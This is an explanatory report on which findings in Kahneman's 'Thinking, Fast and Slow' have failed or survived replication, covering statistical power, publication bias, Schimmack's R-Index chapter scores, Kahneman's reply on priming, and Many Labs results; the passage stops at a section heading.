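# Kahneman's "Thinking, Fast and Slow" after the replication crisis: which findings failed, which held, and what still helps in judging risk

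## What the book claims and what a replication can show

*Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024), is a book for general readers about how people judge and choose, and the errors they tend to make. Much of the research behind it is Kahneman's own, and he did the best-known part with Amos Tversky, a fellow psychologist he began working with in Jerusalem in 1969. Kahneman won the Nobel prize in economics for their joint work in 2002, six years after Tversky died. The book had sold more than a million copies by 2012. Around that time, psychologists began repeating published experiments on a large scale. Many of the repeats failed, including repeats of some experiments Kahneman had relied on. How much a reader can still take from the book depends on exactly what he claimed and on what a failed repeat can prove.

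### Effects, explanation and advice

Kahneman divides thinking into two kinds, using names he took from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 thinking is fast and automatic, with little effort and no feeling of control, as when someone reads the words "bread and" and completes the phrase. System 2 thinking, such as working out 17 × 24, takes attention and effort, so nobody should attempt it while turning a car into heavy traffic. In the opening chapter, which *Scientific American* printed as *Of 2 Minds*, Kahneman calls the systems "fictitious characters" and doesn't assign either to any one part of the brain.

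A heuristic is a mental shortcut for reaching a judgement. Kahneman and Tversky described a shy, helpful man called Steve, "a meek and tidy soul" with a passion for detail, and asked whether he was more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. People judged by resemblance and answered "librarian". The United States has more than 20 male farmers for every male librarian, so resemblance is a poor guide here. Even if the description fitted one librarian in five and only one farmer in fifty, a man who matched it would still be twice as likely to be a farmer.

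A cognitive bias is a systematic difference between people's judgements and a stated standard, such as the laws of probability or the observed facts. For example, when people are asked whether K is more often the first or the third letter of English words, they tend to overrate the first position because words that begin with K come to mind more easily. The standard here is a count of letters in ordinary text, where K is more common in third place.

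Kahneman uses these terms to make different kinds of claims, some of which concern particular experimental effects. The economist Andrei Shleifer (2012) describes a typical effect in his review *Psychologists at the Gate*. Experimenters rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at either 10 or 65. Students wrote down the number, judged whether the percentage of African nations among United Nations members was larger or smaller, and then estimated the percentage. Those who had seen 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who had seen 65 guessed 45%. Anchoring is psychologists' term for this influence of an irrelevant number.

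Kahneman explains such effects with his two-system account. People form an impression quickly and usually accept it because checking takes effort. He illustrates this with a puzzle from the psychologist Shane Frederick's research. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The price that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. More than half of the students who tried it at Harvard, MIT and Princeton gave the intuitive answer, and at less selective universities over 80% failed to check. Kahneman adds that when a question is hard, people often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. He describes a chief investment officer who put tens of millions of dollars into Ford shares after visiting a car show. Instead of judging whether the shares were cheap, the man had judged whether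 he liked the cars. Shleifer admires the account but considers it a metaphor, not yet a model.

Kahneman's advice is modest. He doubts that people can switch off a misleading impression, just as people who have measured two equal lines in an optical illusion still see them as unequal. He recommends learning which situations tend to produce mistakes and making more effort in them when the stakes are high. He also hopes that a shared vocabulary will help colleagues catch one another's errors, which are easier to see than one's own.

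A failed replication is direct evidence against the effect the original experiment reported. Whether it also weakens the explanation for that effect depends on how many other effects support the explanation and whether the explanation requires this one. A failed replication bears even less directly on the book's advice. A negotiator can learn to distrust an arbitrary opening number as long as anchoring is real, whichever theory explains it. Advice about a bias could also be worthless even if the effect replicates every time, because people who know about the bias might still show it.

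### Whose research each part rests on

The book has 38 chapters in five parts.

| Part | Chapters | Subject | Main source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: Two Systems | 1–9 | Fast and slow thinking | Largely cognitive and social psychology by other researchers |
| Two: Heuristics and Biases | 10–18 | Why statistical thinking is hard | Kahneman and Tversky's research on judgement, with later additions |
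| Three: Overconfidence | 19–24 | Excessive trust in what one knows | Mixed: Kahneman's own work and that of many others |
| Four: Choices | 25–34 | Decisions, especially under risk | Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory of 1979 and work that grew out of it |
| Five: Two Selves | 35–38 | Experience and the memory of it | Kahneman's later research on well-being |

Jim Holt (2011), in the review *Two Brains Running*, identifies three phases in Kahneman's career, first on judgement, then choice, then well-being. They match Parts Two, Four and Five of the book fairly well.

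Kahneman wanted the book to present a view of the mind that drew on recent work in cognitive and social psychology, rather than to explain his early research with Tversky. Most of the work he borrowed from others is in Part One. Chapter 3 relies on experiments by the psychologist Roy Baumeister on ego depletion, the claimed weakening of self-control after a person has already used it. Chapter 4 relies on research into behaviour priming, the claimed influence of incidental cues on a person's later actions without their awareness, especially the work of the psychologist John Bargh.

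The book's parts do not exactly separate Kahneman's own research from the research he borrowed, so a reader cannot discard the borrowed material just by skipping Part One. In that part, chapter 2 reports his own measurements of how the pupils widen during mental effort, and the bat-and-ball puzzle in chapter 3 comes from a line of work he shared with Frederick. Later in the book, chapter 24, on optimism and entrepreneurs, relies heavily on other people's studies.

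### Why a small study exaggerates

Judging the replication record requires some understanding of effect sizes, which are standardised measures of how large an effect is. One common measure, d, is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Another, r, is a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Squaring r gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.25 means they share about 6%.

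The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, describe a researcher who offers infants two toys and sees four of the first five prefer the same one. If infants had no preference, a split at least this lopsided would still occur three times in eight, so the p-value is 0.375. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

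Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a psychologist who expects a correlation of 0.35 and recruits 33 people, the number needed to make a correlation of that size significant. The study's power is only about 50%, because the sample correlation is about as likely to fall below the true value as above it. Real studies did no better. Tversky and Kahneman cite the statistician and psychologist Jacob Cohen, who reviewed one volume of a leading journal and found average power of 0.48 for medium effects and 0.18 for small ones.

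Researchers overestimated how often a significant result would replicate. At two professional meetings, Tversky and Kahneman asked psychologists to suppose that an experiment on 20 people had just reached significance, and to estimate the probability that a further group of 10 would give a significant result by itself. The median answer was 0.85, while a reasonable answer is about 0.48, and only 9 of the 84 respondents came near it. The p-value gives a hint of how likely a replication is to succeed. In *A Meta-Scientific Perspective on "Thinking: Fast and Slow"* (2020), on his blog Replicability-Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack explains that a p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to an estimated power of 50%, and a p-value of 0.005 to 80%.

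Low power also makes significant results exaggerate small effects, even when nobody cheats. Suppose the true correlation between two things is 0.15, and a hundred laboratories each test it on 40 people. With 40 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant. Sampling error scatters the results widely around 0.15, and about fifteen of them land above 0.31. Those fifteen laboratories each report an effect at least twice the true size, and their estimates average about 0.39. If each laboratory had tested 1,000 people, a correlation of about 0.06 would have been enough, nearly every laboratory would have found a significant result, and the average would have been the correct 0.15.

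The exaggeration does most harm when journals publish the fifteen significant results and the other eighty-five go unreported. This tendency is called publication bias, and Kahneman came to think that it had misled him. In a reply beneath a blog post about chapter 4, Replicability-Index's *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (2017), he wrote that he had known the priming studies were small and their effects perhaps implausibly large, but had been impressed that so many laboratories agreed. He now saw that the agreement should have been a warning, because low-powered studies of a real effect must sometimes miss it. If ten independent studies each have 50% power, the chance that all ten succeed is less than one in a thousand. An unbroken run of successes therefore suggests that failures went unreported, or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they worked. Kahneman also acknowledged the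 irony that his first paper with Tversky had been about the same mistake of trusting small studies too much.

A direct replication repeats a study with new data and methods as close as possible to the original. For anchoring, that would mean spinning the rigged wheel and asking the question about African nations again. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure, such as asking about the lengths of rivers or the heights of mountains. Conceptual replications can show that an effect is general, but they are weak protection against publication bias, because researchers can blame a failure on the new procedure and leave it unpublished, while successes are published as further support. Kahneman argues in his reply that a large number of unreported failures undermines both conceptual replication and meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many studies.

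A registered report is a study whose plan reviewers accept before anyone knows the results. They judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the method can answer it, and later check that the researchers followed the plan. A null result therefore has the same chance of publication as a positive one. Moin Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers?"*, recommended one such plan, which proposed putting the problems from Tversky and Kahneman's 1971 paper to new respondents.

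### The SCORE results

To judge how often published findings in these fields replicate, this report uses SCORE, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA funded to study how far published research claims can be trusted. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of psychology, economics, business, education, political science and sociology. The teams used original materials where they could, and reviewers examined each plan in advance. Some teams collected new data, and others tested the claim on existing data that the original researchers had not used.

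The most common criterion for replication was a significant result with the same pattern as the original, and 49.3% of the papers met it. About 40% gave a null result, and nearly 10% gave a significant result with a different pattern. Where a paper contributed several claims, each counted as a fraction of the paper. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Psychology was close to the average, with 49.0% of its 58 papers replicating and its median correlation falling from 0.29 to 0.11.

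The 50% replication rate depends on the criterion for success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria, and the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The same pair of studies can yield opposite verdicts under different criteria, for example when a study of 40 people reports a correlation of 0.39 and a replication with 1,000 people finds 0.15.

- The replication is significant in the same direction, so by the usual criterion it succeeds.
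- Pooling the two studies also gives a significant result, so it succeeds again. Pooling produced the 74.8%, and it is generous, since the original success forms part of the test.
- The range of values compatible with the replication, its 95% confidence interval, runs from about 0.09 to 0.21. The original 0.39 lies well outside, so by this criterion the replication fails. This test produced the 28.6%.
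- Under a criterion called "small telescopes", a replication fails if it shows the effect to be smaller than anything the original study had even a one-in-three chance of detecting. Here that limit is about 0.25, and the replication fails.

All four verdicts are reasonable because they are answers to different questions. The first is enough for someone who wants to know whether an effect exists, but anyone who plans to act on its published size should look at the third. Size matters a good deal in a popular book, since a striking experiment interests readers largely because its effect seems big.

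Some of the decline was inevitable because the project took only positive results, which on average overestimate the true effect a little even when nobody hides anything. Selection also affected which studies were finished. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams completed replications for 164, partly according to what they could afford and knew how to do.

The SCORE figures are also a base rate for a literature, and Kahneman's book is not a random sample of it. Most of the book's evidence is older than 2009. Kahneman chose studies partly because they were memorable, which may well have favoured surprising results from small samples. However, some of his and Tversky's demonstrations produce effects large enough to show in a classroom. A figure of about 50% is a sensible starting point for a finding we know nothing else about, but we know a good deal more about most of the findings in the book.

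### What a failed replication does not show

A single failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false, because a real effect can fail to replicate by chance, particularly when the replication is small. Tversky and Kahneman asked psychologists about a student who had found a striking effect in 40 animals, repeated the experiment with 20, and got a weaker, non-significant result in the same direction. The psychologists most often recommended looking for an explanation of the difference between the two groups, but chance could readily produce a difference that large, so it needed no other explanation.

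The SCORE replications were much stronger than that, with a median power of 99.6%. But this is the power to detect an effect as large as the original study reported, and original studies tend to overestimate effects. In the running example, 128 people would give a replication team 99.6% power to detect the published correlation of 0.39, but only about 40% power to detect the true correlation of 0.15. Even if the team did everything properly, it would probably miss the real effect. For an effect three-quarters of the original size, Tyner and colleagues calculated a median power of 94.5% in replications with new data, but the typical effect they found was less than half the original size. A null result from a strong replication is therefore good evidence against the effect as published, but weaker evidence that there is no effect at all.

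The replication may also differ from the original in an important way that nobody noticed. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which feature of the stimulus is supposed to produce the effect. Pointing to such a difference is a fair defence of a single result, but it becomes less convincing as failures accumulate across many laboratories, unless the defenders can name the missing condition and show that the effect returns when they restore it.

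A successful replication can also mislead, because it can share a flaw with the original study and produce the same misleading result. Replications show how people respond but leave open what the responses mean. If each new group of students answers that Steve is a librarian, the pattern is secure, but more repeats can't settle whether the students are reasoning badly or sensibly answering a slightly different question from the one the experimenters had in mind.

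Three views of the book are worth testing against this record. Schimmack, who scored its chapters with a rough measure of replicability called the R-Index, concludes at Replicability-Index that the book's evidence as a whole is unreliable. A more lenient view is that Kahneman and Tversky's research on judgement holds up, while the material borrowed from social psychology does not. A third group of critics accepts that the effects are real but argues that many of them are not errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *Review of Thinking, Fast and Slow by Daniel Kahneman* raises this old doubt: "Are these biases really mistakes?"

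## The view that the book's evidence is unreliable as a body

Ulrich Schimmack's case starts with a mismatch in psychology journals, where more than 90% of results are statistically significant although the typical study has only about 60% power. If researchers published everything, the two figures would match in the long run. Schimmack (2016), in *The Replicability-Index*, proposed "a doping test for science" to measure the gap. In 2017 he, Moritz Heene and Kamini Kesavan used it to score Kahneman's chapter on priming, and in 2020 he published scores for every chapter that mentions empirical results. He recommends reading the book as an eminent psychologist's subjective account of the science.

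### How the R-Index works

The calculation first converts each p-value into a z-score, the distance between the result and zero in standard errors. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z-score of 1.96, and a p-value of 0.005 to 2.81. It then estimates how often a repeat with the same sample size would be significant if the study had measured the true effect exactly. If the true value is 1.96, a repeat will exceed 1.96 half the time, so the estimated power is 50%. If it is 2.81, a repeat fails only when its result is at least 0.85 standard errors too low, which happens about 20% of the time, so the estimated power is 80%. Tversky and Kahneman used much the same calculation in 1971 as one way to reach their answer of about 0.48.

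An estimate of power from a single study's p-value is nearly useless, because studies with very different true power can produce the same p-value. The estimate becomes more precise as studies are added, so Schimmack takes the median estimate across a set of studies.

The inflation rate is the percentage of significant results minus the median estimated power. If ten studies all gave significant results and their median estimated power is 75%, the inflation rate is 25 points. The R-Index is the median estimated power minus the inflation rate, here 50%. Schimmack subtracts the inflation rate because selection distorts the power estimates as well as the success rate. When studies have a true power of 50% and journals print only the significant ones, the printed studies are the half with the stronger results, and their median estimated power rises to 75%. Subtracting 25 points brings it back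 to 50%.

The correction isn't exact at other levels of power. With a true power of 30%, the published studies have a median observed power of about 70% and an index of about 40, which overstates their true power. When true power is high, the index understates it. Schimmack therefore uses the index to rank sets of studies by power, and warns against reading it as an estimate of power.

Studies of effects that don't exist can also have an index above zero. If researchers drop the failed studies, the remaining p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and the index is 22. If they adjust every analysis until p falls just under 0.05, the index is 0, according to *Roy Baumeister's R-Index* (2014), a post on Schimmack's blog. The table compares these benchmarks with three real sets of studies. One set contains ten results from a 2011 article in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that people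 could sense future events. Another contains twelve original studies that Many Labs, an international team, later repeated.

| Set of studies | Significant | Median power | Inflation | R-Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real effects, analyses adjusted to reach p just under 0.05 | 100% | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| Kahneman's chapter 4 | 100% | 57% | 43 | 14 |
| No real effects, null results dropped | 100% | 61% | 39 | 22 |
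| True power of 50%, null results dropped | 100% | 75% | 25 | 50 |
| Bem's experiments on sensing the future | 90% | 71% | 19 | 52 |
| Original studies repeated by Many Labs | 100% | 86% | 14 | 72 |

The Many Labs row gives the method some support, since 10 of the project's 13 findings replicated. But Bem's experiments score 52 even though later researchers failed to replicate his findings, which is a reason to be cautious about the method.

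### The score for the priming chapter

Chapter 4 opens its account of behaviour priming with John Bargh's experiments, in which students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words about old age. Bargh's two results have p-values of 0.008 and 0.039, which convert to 76% and 54% power. Average power is therefore 65% and inflation is 35 points, and subtracting the second from the first gives an index of 30. Nine results on reminders of money have an index of 16. Eleven of the twelve articles score below 50. The exception, with an excellent score of 100, is a study in which people who nodded while testing headphones agreed more with what they heard.

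All 31 results that Schimmack and his colleagues took from these articles are significant. The estimated median power is 57%, the inflation is 43 points and the index is 14. If each study had 57% power, the chance of 31 successes in a row would be 0.57³¹, or about 3 in 100 million. The true power was probably lower, since selection inflates the estimate, and the chance would then be even smaller.

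The chapter's p-values also suggest that its evidence is unreliable. In their post at Replicability-Index, Schimmack and his colleagues list 29 of them individually. Only three are below 0.01, and the other 26 lie between 0.01 and 0.05. With 80% power, about three-quarters of significant results would be expected to fall below 0.01, and even with 50% power, more than half would. If none of the effects existed, a fifth of the significant results would still fall below 0.01 by chance.

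The index of 14 is lower than the 22 expected if there were no real effects and researchers had only left out failed studies. With about thirty results, the difference could be due to chance, or some researchers may have adjusted their analyses to get p-values under 0.05. Neither possibility shows that every effect is zero, because such adjustments can also make a small real effect statistically significant. A related method also gave an estimate of 14% for the chapter's replicability, but its 95% confidence interval extended above 50%. The post nevertheless tells readers to accept none of the studies' conclusions as true. That is sound advice about what the studies can establish, but it is not evidence that the conclusions are false.

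### Kahneman's reply

Kahneman replied in a comment on the post on 14 February 2017, and Retraction Watch's *I placed too much faith in underpowered studies* reports that he confirmed he wrote it. Kahneman (2017) accepted the post's "basic conclusions", but gave no opinion on its statistical techniques or on whether any individual study was valid.

Kahneman wrote in the book that "disbelief is not an option" for the priming studies, and he explained why in his reply. He had reasoned that scientific norms require people to believe an implausible conclusion when a large body of evidence in reputable journals supports it. He still thought this reasonable, and gave climate change as an example, but he added that the argument holds only when all the relevant results are published. Even if every priming hypothesis were true, 31 tests at 57% power would produce about 13 null results, and he had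 seen none. He said he had known everything he needed to moderate his enthusiasm but had not thought it through. When doubts arose, he had hoped that the priming researchers would answer them with stronger evidence, "but this did not happen".

He didn't give up on priming itself. He thought there was adequate evidence for each of its building blocks:

- A word makes related words come to mind more easily.
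- People process some things they don't consciously perceive.
- Thinking of an action helps to set it in motion.

Kahneman saw no reason to draw a sharp line between priming a thought and priming an action, but he now thought the effects could not be as large or as robust as his chapter suggested. He was still attached to every study he had cited and would have been happy to see each one replicated in a large sample. He concluded that authors who review a field should be wary of memorable results from underpowered studies.

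The argument from building blocks makes some priming of behaviour plausible, but it doesn't establish effects as large or long-lasting as those that made the experiments worth putting in a popular book. Jeff Bowers, commenting on the reply, pointed out that priming by words people don't consciously see lasts only seconds, whereas the effects in the chapter are supposed to last longer than a walk down a corridor. Another commenter quoted experiments in which a visible word's effect on recognising related words vanished after 15 seconds, although a third objected that the same experiments had found lasting effects on a different task.

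In the 1971 paper that described Kahneman's mistake in advance, he and Tversky argued that people expect even a small sample to resemble its population, and expect chance to correct itself. Suppose the average IQ of a city's eighth-graders is 100, and the first child in a random sample of 50 has an IQ of 150. The other 49 children should average 100 and nothing will cancel the first score, so the best estimate for the sample's average is 101, though surprisingly many people still say 100.

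Psychologists made the same error with their own data. Tversky and Kahneman asked them to imagine a study of 100 people with 27 significant correlations and estimate how many would be significant again in a sample of 40. Eight to ten would be a generous estimate, but the median answer was 18. The psychologists could also judge replications too harshly. When a second study of 15 people got a weaker result than the first, most of them called it a failure to replicate, even when pooling the two studies would have strengthened the evidence.

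Tversky and Kahneman doubted that experience would correct this, because a researcher can nearly always find a cause for a surprising difference and so never notices the role of chance. They recommended calculating a study's power before running it. They also cited a 1969 paper by Overall showing that low-powered studies, besides wasting effort, raise the share of published positive results that are false. Suppose researchers test 900 effects that don't exist and 100 that do. At the 0.05 significance level, they will get about 45 false positives. With 70% power they will also get 70 true positives, so 39% of their positive results will be false. If power drops to 20%, they will get only 20 true positives, and the false share will rise to 69%.

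Kahneman's concession covers only the priming chapter, but his reasoning applies to the other chapters. They also draw on journals that printed few null results, so agreement among small published studies is weak support throughout the book.

### The scores for the whole book

The first scores for other chapters appeared in December 2016, when the journalist Daniel Engber reported Schimmack's results for 11 chapters in his *Slate* article "The Irony Effect". Two scored 93 and 99, five scored below 40, and the average grade was a C-minus.

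Schimmack gave a fuller set in 2020 and switched from median to mean power. He had originally preferred the median because a single study is as likely to overestimate its power as to underestimate it. He chose the mean because it determines how many studies succeed in the long run. With three studies at 50%, 80% and 90% power, all of them significant, the median is 80% and the index is 60. The mean is 73%, which gives an index of 47. But the switch raised chapter 4's index from 14 to 19, because a few strong results, including the one on nodding, raise its mean power above its median.

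Schimmack fails any chapter that scores below 50, and cites Tversky and Kahneman's remark that no serious investigator would knowingly accept a 50% risk of missing a true effect. Seven chapters fail:

- Chapter 3, on mental effort and self-control
- Chapter 4, on priming
- Chapter 6, on surprise and causes
- Chapter 7, on jumping to conclusions
- Chapter 11, on anchoring
- Chapters 14 and 16, both largely on the neglect of base rates

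Chapter 4 has the lowest score, and chapter 24, on optimism and entrepreneurs, has the highest, at 80. The top score under the old method was 99, so the choice of average can change a chapter's grade considerably.

For the book as a whole, Schimmack used a second method, z-curve, which uses the distribution of the significant z-scores. These scores cluster around 2.8 when studies have 80% power, but pile up just above 1.96 and thin out quickly when studies are weak and only significant results are reported. The method fits a mixture of weaker and stronger studies to the results above 1.96, then calculates how many nonsignificant results those studies would also have produced.

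*An Average Power Primer* (Soto and Schimmack, 2026) defines the two resulting figures. The expected discovery rate is the average power of all the studies that researchers ran, including unpublished studies without significant results. The expected replication rate is the average power of only the significant studies, which is also the share that would be significant again if repeated exactly with the same sample sizes. The replication rate is usually higher because studies with more power are more likely to produce significant results. For Kahneman's book, Schimmack estimated a discovery rate of 12% and a replication rate of 46%. He put the book's replicability somewhere between the two because real replications are rarely exact and tend to succeed less often than the replication rate predicts.

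These numbers are less damning than they sound. In the example of 900 absent effects and 100 real ones tested with 70% power, researchers make 115 discoveries in 1,000 tests, a discovery rate of 11.5%. If they repeat all 115 studies, about 51 (45%) are significant again. Both rates are very close to the book's 12% and 46%, yet 61% of the discoveries in the example are true. Many of the true ones fail on repetition because the studies have only 70% power. A formula that Soto and Schimmack use for the worst case gives a similar answer. If the book's discovery rate of 12% is accurate, at most about 39% of its significant results are false. The book's replication rate of 46% is also close to the 49% success rate that SCORE found for psychology papers, though the two aren't strictly comparable because many SCORE replications had far more power than an exact repeat would have.

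The discovery rate is the more doubtful of the two estimates. In *Concerns about the z-curve method* (2026), the statistician Erik van Zwet explains that studies of nonexistent effects produce few significant results, so the significant results reveal little about how many such studies there were. In a simulation, he found that the method's confidence intervals miss the true value too often, even after z-curve's standard widening of five percentage points. In a follow-up, *Once more about the z-curve method* (2026), he adds that the interval for the share of nonexistent effects often shrinks to exactly zero. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reports a similar weakness in the resampling technique used to produce the intervals.

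The reply on Schimmack's blog, *Concerns About Z-Curve* (2026), cites two large simulation studies that support z-curve and notes that van Zwet's simulations found no problem with the replication rate. Pek and colleagues (2026) go further than van Zwet and advise against using z-curve to evaluate research findings at all. Schimmack and Soto (2026) contest this criticism in *A Response to Pek et al.'s Commentary on Z-Curve*. On the present evidence, the 46% deserves more weight than the 12%, but it too depends on an assumption, in this case that selection for significance is the only distortion. The crowding of p-values just under 0.05 in chapter 4 may mean that researchers had also adjusted their analyses.

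### Problems with the scores

The chapter scores rest on very uneven amounts of evidence. Chapter 5 has 55 results, chapter 24 has eight, and chapters 14 and 16 have two each. A chapter that cited two significant studies, each with 80% power, would still score below 50 more than one time in five. Schimmack acknowledges that the index may be unreliable for small sets. In *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026), he is more cautious about such measures generally, writing that average observed power can be a poor measure of average true power and that the R-Index may raise false alarms. He also reviews simulations in which tests for publication bias had little power with fewer than 100 varied studies. Some tests did work when every null result was missing, as in chapter 4, so the warning applies less to that chapter.

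*Observed vs true statistical power* (2015), a statistics blog post by Shravan Vasishth, argues that the index may also hugely overestimate replicability when true power is very low, because the published effects are so exaggerated. Bem's score of 52 is consistent with that argument.

A scorer must also judge which test should represent a study. One article on reminders of death reported opposite effects on ratings of Christians and Jews. Both tests came from the same people, so Schimmack and his colleagues could count only one, and they chose the slightly stronger. For two other articles, they adopted the looser threshold that the original researchers had used. They left out a study of frowning because it had measured facial muscles, while Kahneman had described it as a study of feelings. These decisions are defensible, but each chapter has only a few results, so different decisions could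 change its grade.

The inflation rate is harder to interpret in a book than in a journal. When every result in a journal is significant, null results are probably missing, but an author explaining discoveries will cite significant results even when researchers have reported their failures honestly. Selection inflates the power estimates whoever did it, so some correction is still reasonable. But a book's inflation rate doesn't show that researchers hid anything. A reader of Retraction Watch asked whether Kahneman might have left out studies that found nothing. His own account makes that unlikely for priming, since the unanimity of the published results had persuaded him. The question remains open for the other chapters.

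An author may also cite one early, weak study of an effect that dozens of later studies have confirmed. The index scores only the cited study. For example, Chapter 11, on anchoring, gets a failing score, yet Engber reports that anchoring passed a replication test and proved much stronger than Kahneman and Tversky had thought.

A high score doesn't make a claim true. Schimmack criticizes chapter 24 despite its top grade. One of its studies links optimism to financial risk-taking precisely enough that the relation is almost certainly real, but the correlation is only 0.09, so the two share less than 1% of their variation. Another shows convincingly that most people rate themselves above average, but psychologists still dispute what that means, because the effect disappears when people rate themselves alongside their friends. In a third, entrepreneurs' optimism predicted slower growth in revenue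 and employment.

An average also can't identify the false findings. Chapter 4 contains the nodding study, which scores 100, alongside studies that score 6, and Schimmack concedes that even if half of the book's results are replicable, readers can't learn which half from the overall estimate. His scores are good evidence that the priming chapter relied on weak studies and a filtered literature, but much weaker evidence about Kahneman's own field. In 2017 Schimmack told a reader of his blog that most of Kahneman and Tversky's studies were credible. Three years later he gave failing grades to the chapters on anchoring and base rates, basing two of those grades on two results each. Direct replications of those effects are a better test than the grades.

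## The view that the research on judgement stands

Most of Kahneman and Tversky's judgement problems fit on half a page and take a minute or two to answer, so anyone who doubts a result can test it on several hundred people online within a day. Defenders of this research argue that its effects are large, easy to repeat and mostly replicated, so the failures in social psychology do it little harm. The record supports them on anchoring and on most of the problems about resemblance. Some later findings in the same field, and one of Tversky's own, have held up less well.

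### Three errors in 36 samples

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of Many Labs, which tested 13 published findings on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 11 of them from outside the United States. Participants did the tasks on a computer in a single session, mostly in random order. Three of the tasks test for errors that Kahneman discusses in the book.

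To test anchoring, Many Labs adapted an experiment published in 1995 by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman, who asked people whether a quantity was larger or smaller than a number that was plainly too high or too low, and then asked for an estimate. Many Labs gave people the number and asked only for the estimate. Its four questions were about the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. In all 36 samples, people's estimates on every question shifted significantly towards the number they were given.

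The effect ranged from a d of 1.17 for the distance question to 2.42 for the babies question. If the estimates follow a bell curve, a d of 1.17 means that the average person who saw the high number gave a larger estimate than about 88% of those who saw the low one. A study needs only 26 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Jacowitz and Kahneman's average across 15 questions was 0.93. Their design differed too much for an exact comparison, but there is no sign that they exaggerated the effect.

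The result does not show why people's estimates move towards the number. The experimenters supplied it, so a participant with no idea how many babies are born in a day could reasonably treat it as a hint. The rigged wheel of fortune is a purer test, because a number on a wheel plainly has nothing to do with Africa. The anchoring effects also varied between samples by more than chance would explain, and Klein and colleagues suggest this may be because people in some samples knew more than those in others about Everest, Chicago or the distance to New York.

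The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance events correct themselves. Many Labs repeated a 2009 study by Daniel Oppenheimer and Benoît Monin that tested whether people apply this belief to past events. Participants imagined walking into a casino and seeing a man roll three dice. Some imagined three sixes, and others imagined two sixes and a three. They then guessed how many times the man had rolled before they came in. Each roll is independent, so three sixes should not suggest a longer session, but people who imagined them guessed a higher number. The effect size was 0.61, close to the original 0.69, and the effect appeared in 83% of the samples when each was analysed separately.

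The sunk cost effect is the tendency to persist with something because one has already paid for it. Participants imagined holding a ticket to see their favourite football team in an important game on a freezing day, and rated how likely they were to go. Those who imagined paying for the ticket were more likely to go than those who imagined getting it free, even though the money was gone whether or not they went. The original study found an effect of 0.23, which fell just short of significance. Many Labs found an effect of 0.27 in more than 6,000 people, which leaves no serious doubt that the effect exists.

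The sunk cost effect was significant in only half of the separate samples, but the results varied no more between samples than chance would produce. Detecting an effect of 0.27 with 80% power takes about 430 people, and most of the samples had fewer than 130. If the 36 teams had published separately, a reader would have seen 18 successes and 18 failures and might have concluded that the effect depended on the country or the laboratory.

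Many Labs also supports the contrast defenders draw between research on judgement and research on priming. Its two clear failures were both priming studies, one using pictures of the American flag and the other pictures of money, and both produced effects of almost exactly zero. Careless participants or unsuitable samples can't easily explain this, because the same people showed very large anchoring effects in the same session. Across the project, the choice of effect accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in results, and the choice of sample for less than 1%.

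The project's high overall success rate does not show how well judgement research as a whole replicates. The organisers wanted short, simple tasks that would run in a web browser, and they already knew that some of the effects were highly replicable.

### Smaller effects in a wider test

In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, giving each task to about half of the samples. Reviewers approved the procedures in advance. By the usual criterion, 15 of the findings (54%) replicated, including several judgement problems. The median effect fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15.

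Two of them test false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others would choose as they do. Participants read a short story that ended in a choice, such as what to do about a traffic ticket. They estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then chose one themselves. In the traffic story, people who chose the first option estimated that 72% of others would choose it too, while people who chose the second estimated that 49% would choose the first. The effect size was 0.95 for this story and 1.18 for one set in a supermarket, both slightly larger than in the original 1977 study.

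Christopher Hsee's less-is-better effect also replicated. Participants imagined that a friend had given them a farewell present, either a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost between $5 and $50 or a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost between $50 and $500. In the replication, which adjusted the prices for inflation, people rated the giver of the scarf as more generous, by 5.50 to 4.61 on a scale from 0 to 6. The effect size was 0.78, slightly larger than Hsee's 0.69. People apparently compare the scarf with other scarves, not with the coat that someone else received. Kahneman uses a related experiment by Hsee, in which people who each saw only one of two dinnerware sets valued the smaller, intact set more than the larger one, which included the same pieces and some broken ones.

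Other effects replicated but were smaller. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, people imagined buying a $15 item and a $125 item, and learned that another branch of the shop, 20 minutes away, sold one of them for $5 less. In the original study, 68% would make the trip to save $5 on the cheaper item, but 29% would do so to save the same $5 on the more expensive one. In a replication with updated goods and prices, the figures were 49% and 32%, and the effect size fell from 1.08 to 0.40.

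The belief that tempting fate brings bad luck had about half as large an effect in the replication as in the original study, 0.18 compared with 0.39. Students in the replication rated how likely the professor was to call on them, on a ten-point scale. Those who imagined coming to class without having done the reading gave an average of 4.58, and those who imagined coming prepared gave 4.14. The belief seems real, but it takes thousands of answers to detect a difference that small.

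### Judging by resemblance

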